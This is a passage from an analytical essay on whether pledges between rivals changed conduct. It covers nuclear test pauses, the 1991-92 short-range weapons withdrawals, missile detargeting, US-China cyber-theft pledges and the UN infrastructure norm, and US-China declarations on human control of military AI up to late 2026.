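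The first explosion came 49 hours after Moscow announced that it would resume testing, according to Time's *Russia*. Fourteen of the 45 explosions that followed exceeded a megaton. The designers put the largest at 50 megatons, while Ogle's account gives 63. Kennedy resumed underground tests in mid-September but waited until the spring of 1962 to test in the atmosphere. For about eight months, only the Soviet Union tested in the atmosphere, partly because Kennedy worried about world opinion and partly because the United States had to rebuild what it had dismantled.

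The pause probably postponed more tests than it prevented. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests from 1953 to 1958, or about 39 a year. The United States and the Soviet Union then tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, which averages more than 50 a year over the four years from 1959 to 1962. The comparison is inexact because the first count excludes underground tests and the second excludes Britain, but it doesn't suggest that the pause reduced testing in the long run.

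### Cover, or a step toward the 1963 treaty

Kennedy believed that the Soviet Union had used the talks to hide its preparations, and he was right about July and August 1961. The whole pause is less likely to have been a trick, since the Soviet Union gave up almost three years of tests and its designers began work on the largest bomb only six weeks before the pause ended. By then the two governments were also in a crisis over Berlin, and France had carried out four tests since early 1960. Soviet diplomats had warned that more French tests might force them to resume. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961), Khrushchev defends the new tests to Indian Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru as a response to Western threats. Such an excuse can indicate that a norm exists, but the tests continued.

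On a more generous reading, the pause led to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, which banned tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. The pause did give negotiators time, and by the spring of 1960 they had agreed on the outline of a broader ban. Only the number of inspections and the length of a pause on small underground tests remained open. Then the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit that might have settled both questions collapsed.

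The 1963 treaty, however, was a different bargain because it left out underground tests, the only kind that seemed to need inspectors. The two sides had been unable to agree on inspections. The United States at first wanted 20 a year and later considered five or six, while the Soviet Union never offered more than three. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The United States had suggested a limited ban as early as 1959, during the pause, but Khrushchev rejected it until 1963. In the meantime, the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments and the resumed tests had spread more fallout, so the end of the pause may have contributed as much to the treaty as the pause itself. Adamsky and Smirnov deny that their 50-megaton bomb produced the treaty, though they think it may have helped indirectly.

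Even the treaty did little to limit the weapons. Both countries moved their tests underground, and Burr and Montford point out that testing there became routine.

### The withdrawals of 1991 and 1992

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev responded with his own promises eight days later. Boris Yeltsin, the president of newly independent Russia, repeated and extended them in January 1992. These statements became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

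| Weapons | Bush, September 1991 | Gorbachev, October 1991 | Yeltsin, January 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and short-range missiles on land | Bring all home and destroy them | Destroy all, and nuclear mines too | End production and continue destruction |
| Short-range weapons of ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft | Remove all, destroy many and store the rest | Remove all, destroy some and store the rest | Destroy a third |
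| Air defense warheads | Not included | Move to storage and destroy some | Destroy half |
| Bombs for short-range aircraft | Keep some in Europe | Store them if the United States does too | Destroy half, and store the rest if the United States does too |

A common outside estimate is that the two sides took about 17,000 weapons out of service, most of them Soviet. The American figures are fairly well known and include roughly 2,000 artillery shells and short-range missile warheads. The Soviet figures are much less certain because Moscow never published how many weapons it started with. Estimates of its 1991 stockpile of short-range weapons run from about 12,000 to almost 22,000.

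Outsiders could confirm some of the weapons' movements but not their destruction. By May 1992 the former Soviet republics had sent their short-range weapons to Russia, and in July Bush said the American withdrawal was complete. Ukraine had paused its shipments in March because it could not tell whether Russia was destroying the warheads, and resumed them after Russia agreed to let Ukrainian observers watch the destruction. Ukraine could insist on this because it still held some of the weapons. The United States had not asked for the same right in return for its own withdrawal.

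Russia told other governments in 2000 that it had removed all short-range weapons from its ships, destroyed the share of naval, air defense and aircraft weapons that Yeltsin had promised, and nearly finished destroying those held by its ground forces. In 2004 Stephen Rademaker, a senior State Department official, said there was considerable concern that Russia had not kept all its commitments. Moscow replied that these were voluntary gestures, not obligations, and that it had carried them out almost completely. American officials repeated the charge in 2020. The dispute is mostly about the ground forces, which have since received new missiles that can carry either nuclear or ordinary warheads. Nobody outside Russia can count the warheads in storage, so neither side can prove its case.

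In 2023 Russia also said it had moved short-range nuclear weapons into Belarus. Yeltsin had not explicitly promised to keep them out, but the move reversed one of the main results of 1992.

### Why three presidents acted so fast

The United States and the Soviet Union took nine years to negotiate START, the treaty on long-range weapons they signed in July 1991. The short-range withdrawals were largely complete within a year of Bush's speech, at least in the sense that the weapons had been moved.

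The weapons Bush gave up had lost most of their military purpose. Germany had reunified and the Warsaw Pact had dissolved, so American nuclear artillery in West Germany could now hit only friendly territory or countries that had left the Soviet alliance. Many naval officers disliked having nuclear weapons on their ships because they took up space and complicated visits to foreign ports. This is a selection effect, at least on the American side, because Bush gave up weapons that had little remaining use and kept the bombs in Europe that NATO still wanted.

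Fear of losing control of the weapons added urgency. In August 1991, Soviet officials who opposed Gorbachev's reforms held him captive in Crimea for three days and took the briefcase he could use to authorize a nuclear launch. The coup failed, but the republics were leaving the Soviet Union with thousands of small nuclear weapons on their territory. The American and Soviet governments both wanted those weapons in fewer, safer places. The Soviet Union dissolved less than three months after Gorbachev's announcement, so a treaty would probably have come too late.

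Because the presidents used parallel statements, they did not need ratification or an agreed definition of a short-range weapon, and neither military had to open its storage bunkers to the other. But relying on parallel statements also made the later dispute over compliance impossible to settle.

The pledges led to changes that would not have happened otherwise. The Soviet army had begun moving some weapons out of unstable areas before 1991, but Bush's announcement gave Gorbachev a reason to order a much larger withdrawal without appearing to disarm alone. Both leaders solved this coordination problem by starting with weapons they could spare.

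### Missiles aimed at the ocean

President Bill Clinton and Yeltsin promised in January 1994 that by the end of May they would stop aiming long-range missiles at each other's countries. Russia exchanged similar promises with Britain and China that year, and Clinton and Chinese President Jiang Zemin did the same in June 1998.

American crews removed the target data from missiles on submarines. They aimed the older land-based Minuteman III missiles at open ocean, because their guidance computers needed a target. Russia said it had taken similar steps. The missiles stayed ready to fire, with the same warheads and crews. The pledge did not address who decides on a launch, which is the subject of the later American–Chinese statement on human control.

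Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer who studied both countries' command systems, estimated that either side could restore the old targets within seconds. Neither side could verify the other's targeting, because a missile looks the same from outside whatever its computer contains. An inspector would have had to read the guidance software, which neither military would allow, and the targets could have been changed back before the inspector left the silo.

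The pledge's one practical benefit was that a Minuteman launched by accident would have landed in the sea. Blair reported that a Russian missile launched without authorization would have switched back to its wartime target, so Americans may not have gained the same protection.

The detargeting pledge made little difference in a crisis in January 1995. Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile because Norway's advance notice had not reached them. The alarm reached Yeltsin, and his nuclear briefcase was activated, eight months after the two countries had stopped aiming missiles at each other. He had only minutes to decide, and detargeting had not given him more time. Clinton still told voters in his 1996 campaign that no Russian missiles were aimed at American children. His use of the pledge is the clearest nuclear example of a declaration serving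 as cover, though both governments appear to have done exactly what they promised.

### Test pauses since the 1990s

The Soviet Union unilaterally stopped nuclear testing in August 1985 but resumed in February 1987 because the United States would not join. In October 1991 Gorbachev announced another halt, for one year, and this time other countries also paused. France did so in April 1992, and the US Congress imposed a pause that autumn. The United States conducted its last explosive test on 23 September 1992. China kept testing until July 1996, then announced a pause. France broke its pause in 1995 with six tests in the Pacific, despite protests around the world, and then closed its test site permanently. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and have since observed pauses, while North Korea carried out six tests between 2006 and 2017.

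These testing pauses no longer rest on pledges alone, because most nuclear powers have signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The treaty has 188 signatories but isn't in force because it lacks nine of the ratifications it requires, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). One of the nine is Russia's, which Moscow withdrew in 2023 to match the United States. Signatories should still not defeat the treaty's purpose, which gives the pauses some legal support but no right of inspection.

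President Donald Trump put the American pause in doubt in October 2025, when he told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) noted in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and does so all the time without nuclear explosions. The energy secretary said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Vladimir Putin nevertheless asked Russian officials for proposals on preparing tests.

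In early 2026 the United States accused China of setting off a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. Data from the treaty's monitoring network and other seismic stations are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association. A country can hide a small test by setting off the device in a large underground cavity, which weakens the shock wave. Under ideal conditions the seismic signal can fall by a factor of about 70, so a one-kiloton explosion would look like one of about 14 tons. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the American agency that maintains the warheads, set off ordinary explosives underground in Nevada to learn how to detect low-yield tests, and announced it the same day (NNSA 2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, linked the experiment to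 the accusation against China.

On-site inspections could help settle such accusations, but the treaty allows them only after it enters into force. Robert Floyd, who heads the organization preparing for its entry into force, told Kommersant in November 2026 that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, were practicing an inspection in Namibia. A voluntary arrangement could come sooner. Atwood and Winkie (2026) report in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the Trump administration is pushing for such visits with China. These would do more to sustain the pause than another declaration, if they included the test sites.

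By mid-November 2026, the United States had not resumed explosive tests. RT reported that September that Russia's foreign ministry had called Trump's instruction a direct threat to the pause in testing but said Russia was still observing its own. In November, according to Vedomosti, the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov warned that Russia would respond if the United States tested. Both governments still say they would test only if the other side provoked it. This is evidence of a norm, although the Soviet Union said much the same before it resumed testing in 1961.

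Self-interest has also supported the pause. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 tests, Russia inherited the results of 715, and China has carried out only 45. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) reports specialists' view that new American tests would lead other countries to test too and allow them to catch up. Keeping the pause therefore preserves an American advantage. China has more to gain from new tests, so its restraint since 1996 is stronger evidence that the pause affects conduct, unless the American accusation is true.

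### How long it takes to go back

| Pledge | Cost of keeping it | Chance of detecting a breach | Time needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test pause, 1958–61 | Low at first, then higher as new designs accumulated | High, except for small underground tests | About six weeks for the Soviet series; about eight months before American tests in the atmosphere |
| Short-range weapons, 1991–92 | Low, since most were unwanted | Fair for weapons back on bases, poor for those in storage | Days or weeks for stored weapons, years for destroyed ones |
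| Detargeting, 1994 | Almost none | None | Seconds |
| Test pauses since the 1990s | Low for the United States and Russia, higher for China | High, except for very small tests | Months for a simple American test, two to three years for one with full instruments |

One measure of a pledge's value to a rival is how long it takes to reverse. If the other side needs two years to reverse it and you would notice within a month, you have 23 months to respond. If the other side needs ten seconds, you have gained nothing you could rely on in a crisis. By this measure, the destruction of the artillery shells was the most valuable step and detargeting the least.

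How easily a government can reverse a pledge doesn't predict how long the pledge will last. A government could end its pause in nuclear testing within months, but most have kept theirs for three decades because each expects to be worse off if the others resume testing. The American pledge against destructive anti-satellite tests depends on the same kind of calculation.

A pledge can also be harder for one side to reverse than for the other. In 1958 the United States dismantled its test facilities while the Soviet Union kept the ability to test at short notice, so Moscow gained more from the pause than Washington did. Something similar may be happening with the weapons covered by the 1991 pledges. The United States stored its nuclear cruise missiles for ships and submarines for about two decades and then scrapped them. Congress has since ordered a new missile, which the navy does not expect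 to have before the 2030s, while Russia still has short-range naval warheads in storage.

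## Did pledges on cyber operations reduce hacking between rivals?

Pledges on cyber operations seem to have reduced hacking between rivals only a little, and not for long. In September 2015 the United States and China promised not to steal each other's trade secrets for commercial gain. Most of the fall in known Chinese intrusions came before that promise, and within about three years American officials said China was breaking it. A UN norm from the same year against damaging critical infrastructure didn't stop Russia from cutting off electricity in Ukraine, or China from entering the networks of American utilities. Such promises are hard to check because the weapons are software, governments keep them secret, and a victim often can't tell who used them. Promises about military AI are hard to check for much the same reasons.

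### What Obama and Xi promised

Obama and Xi announced their promise in Washington on 25 September 2015. According to The White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The promise therefore did not prohibit a government from stealing the plans of a fighter plane for its own air force, or from hiding in a power company's network to prepare for a war. It also did not prohibit stealing personnel records, as Chinese hackers did when they took 22 million of them from the US Office of Personnel Management.

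By its own account, the United States gave up nothing. Obama said at the leaders' news conference that his government did not spy for commercial gain (The American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015). Few other countries would recognize the American distinction between spying for the state and spying for companies, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016). The distinction also meant that Washington had no commercial theft of its own to resume if China broke the promise, so it needed some other penalty.

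The September 2015 pledge between the United States and China on cyber theft named no penalty, but China had good reason to expect one, because the United States had been preparing it for more than a year. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with hacking companies that included U.S. Steel, Alcoa and Westinghouse. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on foreign hackers. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit* quotes him calling the theft "an act of aggression that has to stop" nine days before the pledge was announced. Newspapers reported that sanctions on Chinese companies were nearly ready. After the announcement Obama asked, "are words followed by actions?", and kept the sanctions available.

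### FireEye's count of intrusions

The best public figures come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. The report covers 262 intrusions from early 2013 to May 2016 by 72 groups that the company believed worked from China or for Chinese interests. Of these intrusions, 182 affected American organizations and the rest affected organizations in 25 other countries.

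MIT Technology Review puts the peak at just over 70 a month in September 2013, while FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives more than 70 for April 2014. The monthly count had fallen to about 10 by the start of September 2015, before the pledge, and was below five in May 2016. FireEye dates the start of the decline to mid-2014.

The count fell from 70 to 10 between April 2014 and September 2015, an average drop of about 11% a month. At that rate, it would have reached about four in May 2016. FireEye found roughly that number, so by this baseline the pledge made no difference.

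The baseline may understate the pledge's effect, though. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that the steepest drop came in the summer before the agreement. If China cut back because it expected to make a promise and be held to it, the negotiations caused some of that drop. FireEye suggested that China may instead have wanted to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit. The threat of sanctions was also at its height that summer, so the timing can't distinguish between these explanations.

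FireEye could see only intrusions on its clients' networks and others it investigated. Its monthly chart also counts active intrusions, so a long one apparently appears in several months, and part of the fall could have come from victims removing hackers sooner. The company did not publish separate monthly figures for the United States and the other 25 countries. Those figures would have helped test the pledge's effect, because in September 2015 China had made it only to the United States.

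FireEye sold security products, so it had little commercial reason to report less hacking. When it laid off about a tenth of its staff that August, its executives blamed the downturn in Chinese activity. It did have a reason to credit public exposure for the decline, since its Mandiant unit had exposed a Chinese army hacking unit in 2013. The heads of the National Security Agency and the CIA also said in 2016 that they were seeing less hacking from China. Their agencies have sources that FireEye lacks, so the decline in detected intrusions was probably real.

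### Indictments, army reform and quieter hackers

The decline began soon after the indictments of May 2014. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, credited the indictments, along with the 2013 exposure and the threat of sanctions. The officers charged would never stand trial, so it is not obvious why the indictments would have had much effect. The indictments may have worked by embarrassing Beijing, or by showing Chinese leaders what some of their own units were doing.

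Some of those units were probably hacking for private profit. According to the indictment, a Chinese state-owned company hired the accused officers' unit to build a secret database of corporate intelligence. Xi had begun an anti-corruption campaign in 2013, and by January 2015 investigators were pursuing 16 senior officers. James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told MIT Technology Review that China was keeping the agreement because it wanted a modern, less corrupt army. If Lewis is right, the pledge is an example of selection, because Xi promised Obama he would stop something he already wanted to stop. FireEye's chief intelligence strategist, Daniel McWhorter, also thought China could make the promise because it had already changed direction.

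The reorganization of the Chinese army probably explains less of the fall in hacking. A senior manager at FireEye thought it might have contributed to an "administrative lull", but the largest change, a new force that combined cyber and space units, came on 31 December 2015, after most of the fall had happened.

Chinese hackers may also have become better at hiding. Greg Austin of the EastWest Institute believed they had moved from taking everything they could find to stealing selected items. Michael Chertoff, a former US homeland security secretary, imagined Beijing telling them to "cool the hot-rodding". Later charges give this explanation some support. In December 2018 American prosecutors accused two Chinese men of hacking companies that manage other firms' computer systems, in a campaign under way since about 2014. One such intrusion can give hackers access to the networks of many clients,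 so the number of intrusions could fall while a good deal of theft continued.

Chinese hackers also turned to targets that the pledge didn't cover. FireEye and other companies told Reuters that Chinese groups were spying more on political and military targets in Russia, Japan, South Korea and the Middle East. China and Russia had signed a cybersecurity agreement in May 2015, which newspapers described as a promise not to hack each other, but it evidently didn't protect Russian agencies. China's security needs, rather than its pledge to the United States, could explain the new targets.

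Segal (2016), in *Cyber Week in Review*, warned against reading FireEye's figures as proof that the pledge was working. The figures are better evidence that pressure and Chinese politics reduced one easily detected kind of hacking, and that the pledge described a change that had already happened.

### The return of commercial theft

By late 2018 American officials no longer said that China was complying with the agreement. In November Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond its limits, although he thought that hacking had dropped sharply at first. When prosecutors announced the December charges, the deputy attorney general accused China of violating its 2015 commitment, and China denied it. The two countries were by then in a trade war, so the restraint did not last once relations worsened.

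The ministerial dialogue set up by the 2015 agreement didn't last either. It was supposed to meet twice a year, alongside a new hotline, and China sent senior officials to the second round in June 2016. The first Trump administration replaced it with a broader dialogue on law enforcement, which met in October 2017 and apparently not again. Cyberattacks returned to the agenda in 2026, when Washington reportedly planned to bring up attacks directed by AI (Stan, 2026, *What the US-China AI talks are really about*).

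Proving that a government broke its pledge is difficult even when investigators find the hackers, because a breach depends on what the government knew and intended. FireEye saw one group collect files on navigation software from an American company between August 2015 and March 2016. The files could help an army or a manufacturer, and FireEye wrote that it could not classify such cases without knowing how the hackers used the data.

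China's use of contractors makes it even harder to show that the government "knowingly" supported a theft. The Justice Department has charged 12 Chinese nationals, including employees of a private company called i-Soon, with hacking at the direction of two Chinese ministries. In August 2026 the department seized the platforms of another contractor. The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve* describes this contractor as a supplier of stolen data to the Chinese army and intelligence services. The FBI said the group also had customers outside the government. If one of them was a company that bought trade secrets, Beijing could say it hadn't known.

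*The Cyber Gap* (Ferren, Segal and Doshi, September 2026) still calls Chinese economic espionage an enduring challenge, but it describes China's access to civilian infrastructure as newer and more dangerous.

### The UN norm on critical infrastructure

In July 2015, experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, agreed on voluntary norms for cyber activity. Under one norm, states should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that breaks their international obligations and intentionally damages critical infrastructure serving the public. American officials usually described this as a peacetime rule. Stanford APARC's *Xi Jinping's Visit to Washington* says Obama and Xi committed not to target such infrastructure in peacetime, but the White House's summary contains no such promise, only a statement welcoming the experts' report.

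The norm and the US–China pledge leave a large gap between them.

| What hackers do | US–China pledge | UN norm |
|---|---|---|
| Steal a company's designs for its competitor, on government orders | Covered | Not covered |
| Steal the same designs for their own army | Not covered | Not covered |
| Spy on telephone networks | Not covered | Not covered |
| Hide in a power company's network and wait | Not covered | Not clearly covered |
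| Cut off the power | Not covered | Covered |

The norm had no visible effect on Russian conduct. On 23 December 2015, the UN General Assembly called on states to follow the experts' report. The same day, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for several hours. A year later, another attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over these and other attacks, and Russia denied involvement. Russia could not easily argue that the norm applied only in peacetime, because it also denied that it was fighting in Ukraine. Its hackers continued to attack the grid after the full invasion of 2022.

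China's record is different. OODA Loop notes that nobody has tied China to destructive cyberattacks, although its hackers have had plenty of opportunity. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) reports that the group Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon began to enter infrastructure networks in Guam and on the American mainland in mid-2021. Microsoft exposed the group in May 2023 and concluded with medium confidence that it was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

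American intelligence agencies have since been more definite. In a March 2025 assessment quoted by MeriTalk, they described a campaign to gain access to infrastructure "for attacks during crisis or conflict". A year later, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026) said that China and Russia were both continuing "pre-positioning efforts", although BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* points out that this edition doesn't mention Volt Typhoon by name. The Office expected Chinese cyberattacks to cause "significant but recoverable disruptions" to American transport if the United States intervened in a war over Taiwan.

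If these assessments are right, China has prepared to damage infrastructure but has not yet done so, and has kept to the letter of the norm. It has probably held back because an attack in peacetime would reveal its hidden access, let the Americans close it and invite retaliation, rather than because of the norm. China does better to save that access for a war. The United States may have made a similar calculation. The New York Times reported in 2019 that American operators had placed code in Russia's electricity grid, though President Trump denied it.

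### Years between an intrusion and an answer

Investigators seldom have conclusive proof of who broke into a network. FireEye says it compares clues such as the language settings in malicious software, the hours the hackers work, and the servers and tools they use. A careful group can fake some of these clues and send its traffic through other people's equipment. Volt Typhoon routed its traffic through hundreds of home and office routers in the United States, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking*. The contractor whose platforms the United States seized in August 2026 could make an attack seem to come from another country or from the victim's own area.

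This takes time to investigate. American investigators had followed that contractor since 2018 but took eight years to shut down its platforms. Lawfare describes another example, a Chinese network of hijacked devices that operated from May 2020 until September 2024.

Delay weakens a promise even if the truth always comes out in the end. Return to the captains' game with the strong temptation, and count each meeting as a year. A side that cheats in secret gets 4 points a year instead of 3 until its rival responds, and 1 point a year after that. If the response takes k years and δ is the weight on the next year, restraint pays only when

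2δᵏ ≥ 1 − δᵏ, or δ ≥ (1/3)^(1/k).

To keep its word, a government must give the future a weight of at least 0.33 if the victim takes one year to identify the hacker and respond, 0.58 if it takes two and 0.87 if it takes eight. With other payoffs too, a slower response means a government has to be more patient to keep its word.

### What a denial is worth

A state's denial of hacking is very weak evidence that it accepts a rule against hacking infrastructure. States also deny ordinary spying, which no norm forbids. In 2013 a Chinese spokesman called hacking accusations "irresponsible and unprofessional", two years before China endorsed either the pledge or the norm. A Soviet officer making excuses for a collision had to address the rule because the other navy had seen his ship, whereas a government accused of hacking can simply deny any involvement.

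In 2024 Chinese state agencies called the Volt Typhoon story an American fabrication. The Wall Street Journal later reported that in private that December, Chinese officials made indirect remarks that American officials understood to mean that China was behind the intrusions and that American support for Taiwan was the reason. If that account is right, the remarks served as a threat while the public denial protected China's reputation.

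Accusations have been somewhat more useful, because allies can cite the norms as a common standard. In July 2021, after a large hack of Microsoft's email servers, the European Union urged China to follow the UN norms, and the United States, Britain and NATO criticized China the same day. Joint statements like these make it easier for governments to agree on sanctions, but they do little harm to the accused if no further action follows.

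It would be better evidence of a norm if hackers left a network, or a government disciplined them, after an accusation. Volt Typhoon instead built another network of hijacked devices after American agents removed its software from hijacked routers in December 2023, according to *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reported that the hackers had used this rapidly changing set of devices to enter hundreds of infrastructure networks.

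## What have the United States and China declared about military AI, and has either changed its conduct?

Neither the United States nor China has visibly changed how it buys or uses military AI because of a declaration. In their clearest joint promise, in November 2024, they agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States already followed this practice, and China had little reason to stop following it. They reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen two years later, but it is known mainly from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's description, and China's published accounts of the meeting don't include it. Both governments have confirmed that they plan to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. This would be new, but they have not announced which incidents they would report.

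### The Hague, Seoul and Lima

In February 2023 the Dutch government hosted the first international summit on responsible military AI, in The Hague. More than 50 governments, including those of the United States and China, endorsed a short, very general call to action. At the same summit the US State Department presented its own, more detailed Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and published the final version that November. Under the declaration, states should test their systems, train the people who use them and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. They should also keep military AI within "a responsible human chain of command and control". More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, but China has not.

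The February draft had also asked states to keep people in control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions about the use of nuclear weapons. The State Department left this provision out of the final version. At a summit in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding "blueprint for action" that included the same provision. China attended the summit but did not endorse the blueprint.

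Two months later, on 16 November 2024, President Joe Biden met President Xi Jinping in Lima. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) reported that both had affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese government's account included the same commitment. The two leaders also agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, without defining either word.

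The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Seoul blueprint also covers the work that informs that decision. Suppose an AI system mistakes harmless satellite data for a missile launch, and a president with ten minutes to respond orders a nuclear strike. This would be consistent with the Lima statement, because a person made the decision. The blueprint would also require people to take part in judging the warning, because the warning informed the decision. AI is much more likely to enter nuclear command through warning and analysis than through a machine that launches missiles, so the Lima statement doesn't cover the more likely danger.

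### A Coruña, Beijing and Washington

Spain hosted the third summit on military AI in A Coruña in February 2026. About 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its declaration, which affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged states to share information on how they oversee them. The United States declined, although it had endorsed the texts from The Hague and Seoul. China also declined, as it had in Seoul. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because each wanted responsible limits but feared restricting itself while its adversaries went ahead.

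The United States and China preferred to talk to each other directly, and they agreed to hold talks on AI when President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described a wider agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai described the two sides as looking for a manageable way to sustain a long-term AI dialogue.

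Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed the subject in New York that September. According to Lonergan, American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported the exchange together with that week's trade consultations. The officials in charge therefore came from economic ministries, whereas the negotiators of the 1972 naval agreement included officers who could explain what a captain would be able to do.

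China's commerce ministry called the September exchange the first AI dialogue between the two countries, although American and Chinese officials had discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. That meeting did not lead to regular talks.

Trump and Xi then met at the White House on 24 September. The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for SI incidents. Super intelligence is the Trump administration's name for advanced AI. China's official list of results, reported in Wang's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), included the same dialogue, November date and channel. It kept the term artificial intelligence, although the White House had said that the leaders agreed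 to use the new term.

The two governments differed more on human control. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, quotes Xi as saying that the countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and that "AI must be kept under human control". The ministry presented these as Xi's views, not as an agreement, and they weren't specifically about weapons. The AI passage that The Korea Times quotes from the American fact sheet doesn't mention human control. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

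In October, after the summit, a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been very short and that the two countries would discuss specific problems in November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* listed what they still had to decide: which AI risks counted as major, which incidents a government must report and how quickly, what information it must share, and what would happen if it failed to report. The article warned against leaving the channel as a spoken promise.

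### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two sides would share AI testing methods. Bessent also expected them to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to ChinaTechNews.com. Exchanging practices would not have committed either military to anything.

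Ten days later, after the summit, he described something stronger, in three statements with different meanings. In his CNBC interview, as AsiaOne reported it, he first said that people should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that neither side would launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

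These versions would have very different effects on warships' close-in defenses. Both navies have guns that can detect and shoot at an incoming missile automatically, because a sailor may be too slow. The first version might prohibit these guns, depending on whether switching on the automatic mode counts as human involvement. The second would permit them if shooting down one missile isn't a major action. The third would permit almost anything once a general had ordered the operation, including a swarm of drones that chose all its own targets. No military is known to start major operations without a commander, so both countries already comply with the third version.

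All three also leave "involved" undefined. The person might choose the target, approve a machine's choice or only watch a screen with a button to stop the attack. As Udinmwen noted, neither government has explained which it means. Neither has published a definition of a major military action either.

Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report of the meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), adds only one remark by Trump to Xi's general appeal for human control. In that remark, Trump calls for more cooperation in farm products, energy and super intelligence, which concerns trade more than restraint. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, which could later include a text on military AI.

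Trump and Xi had a better opportunity for a written promise that same day, when they also signed a statement with Russian President Vladimir Putin. According to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but did not mention AI. Adding one sentence from the Lima statement would have extended its promise to Russia. The omission suggests that AI in nuclear command was not a priority for all three, but it doesn't show that anyone refused, since the declaration has only four points and one of them is about petroleum.

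It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue promised for November took place. Neither Chinese report of the leaders' meeting mentions a session. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026) still described the next round as scheduled for that month. The promised dialogue may have been the leaders' own conversation, as The Korea Times expected in September. If so, the officials who would have to define incidents and reporting times may not have met.

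| Text | United States | China | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Wrote it | Did not endorse | Testing, training and a responsible chain of command |
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Includes human control over actions that inform nuclear use |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | Confirmed | Confirmed | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
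| A Coruña declaration, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Human responsibility for AI-powered weapons |
| Beijing summit, May 2026 | Agreed | Agreed | Talks on AI |
| Washington summit, September 2026 | Confirmed | Confirmed | A dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Described by Bessent | Xi's general appeal for human control | Human involvement in military decisions, undefined |

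### What both governments required already

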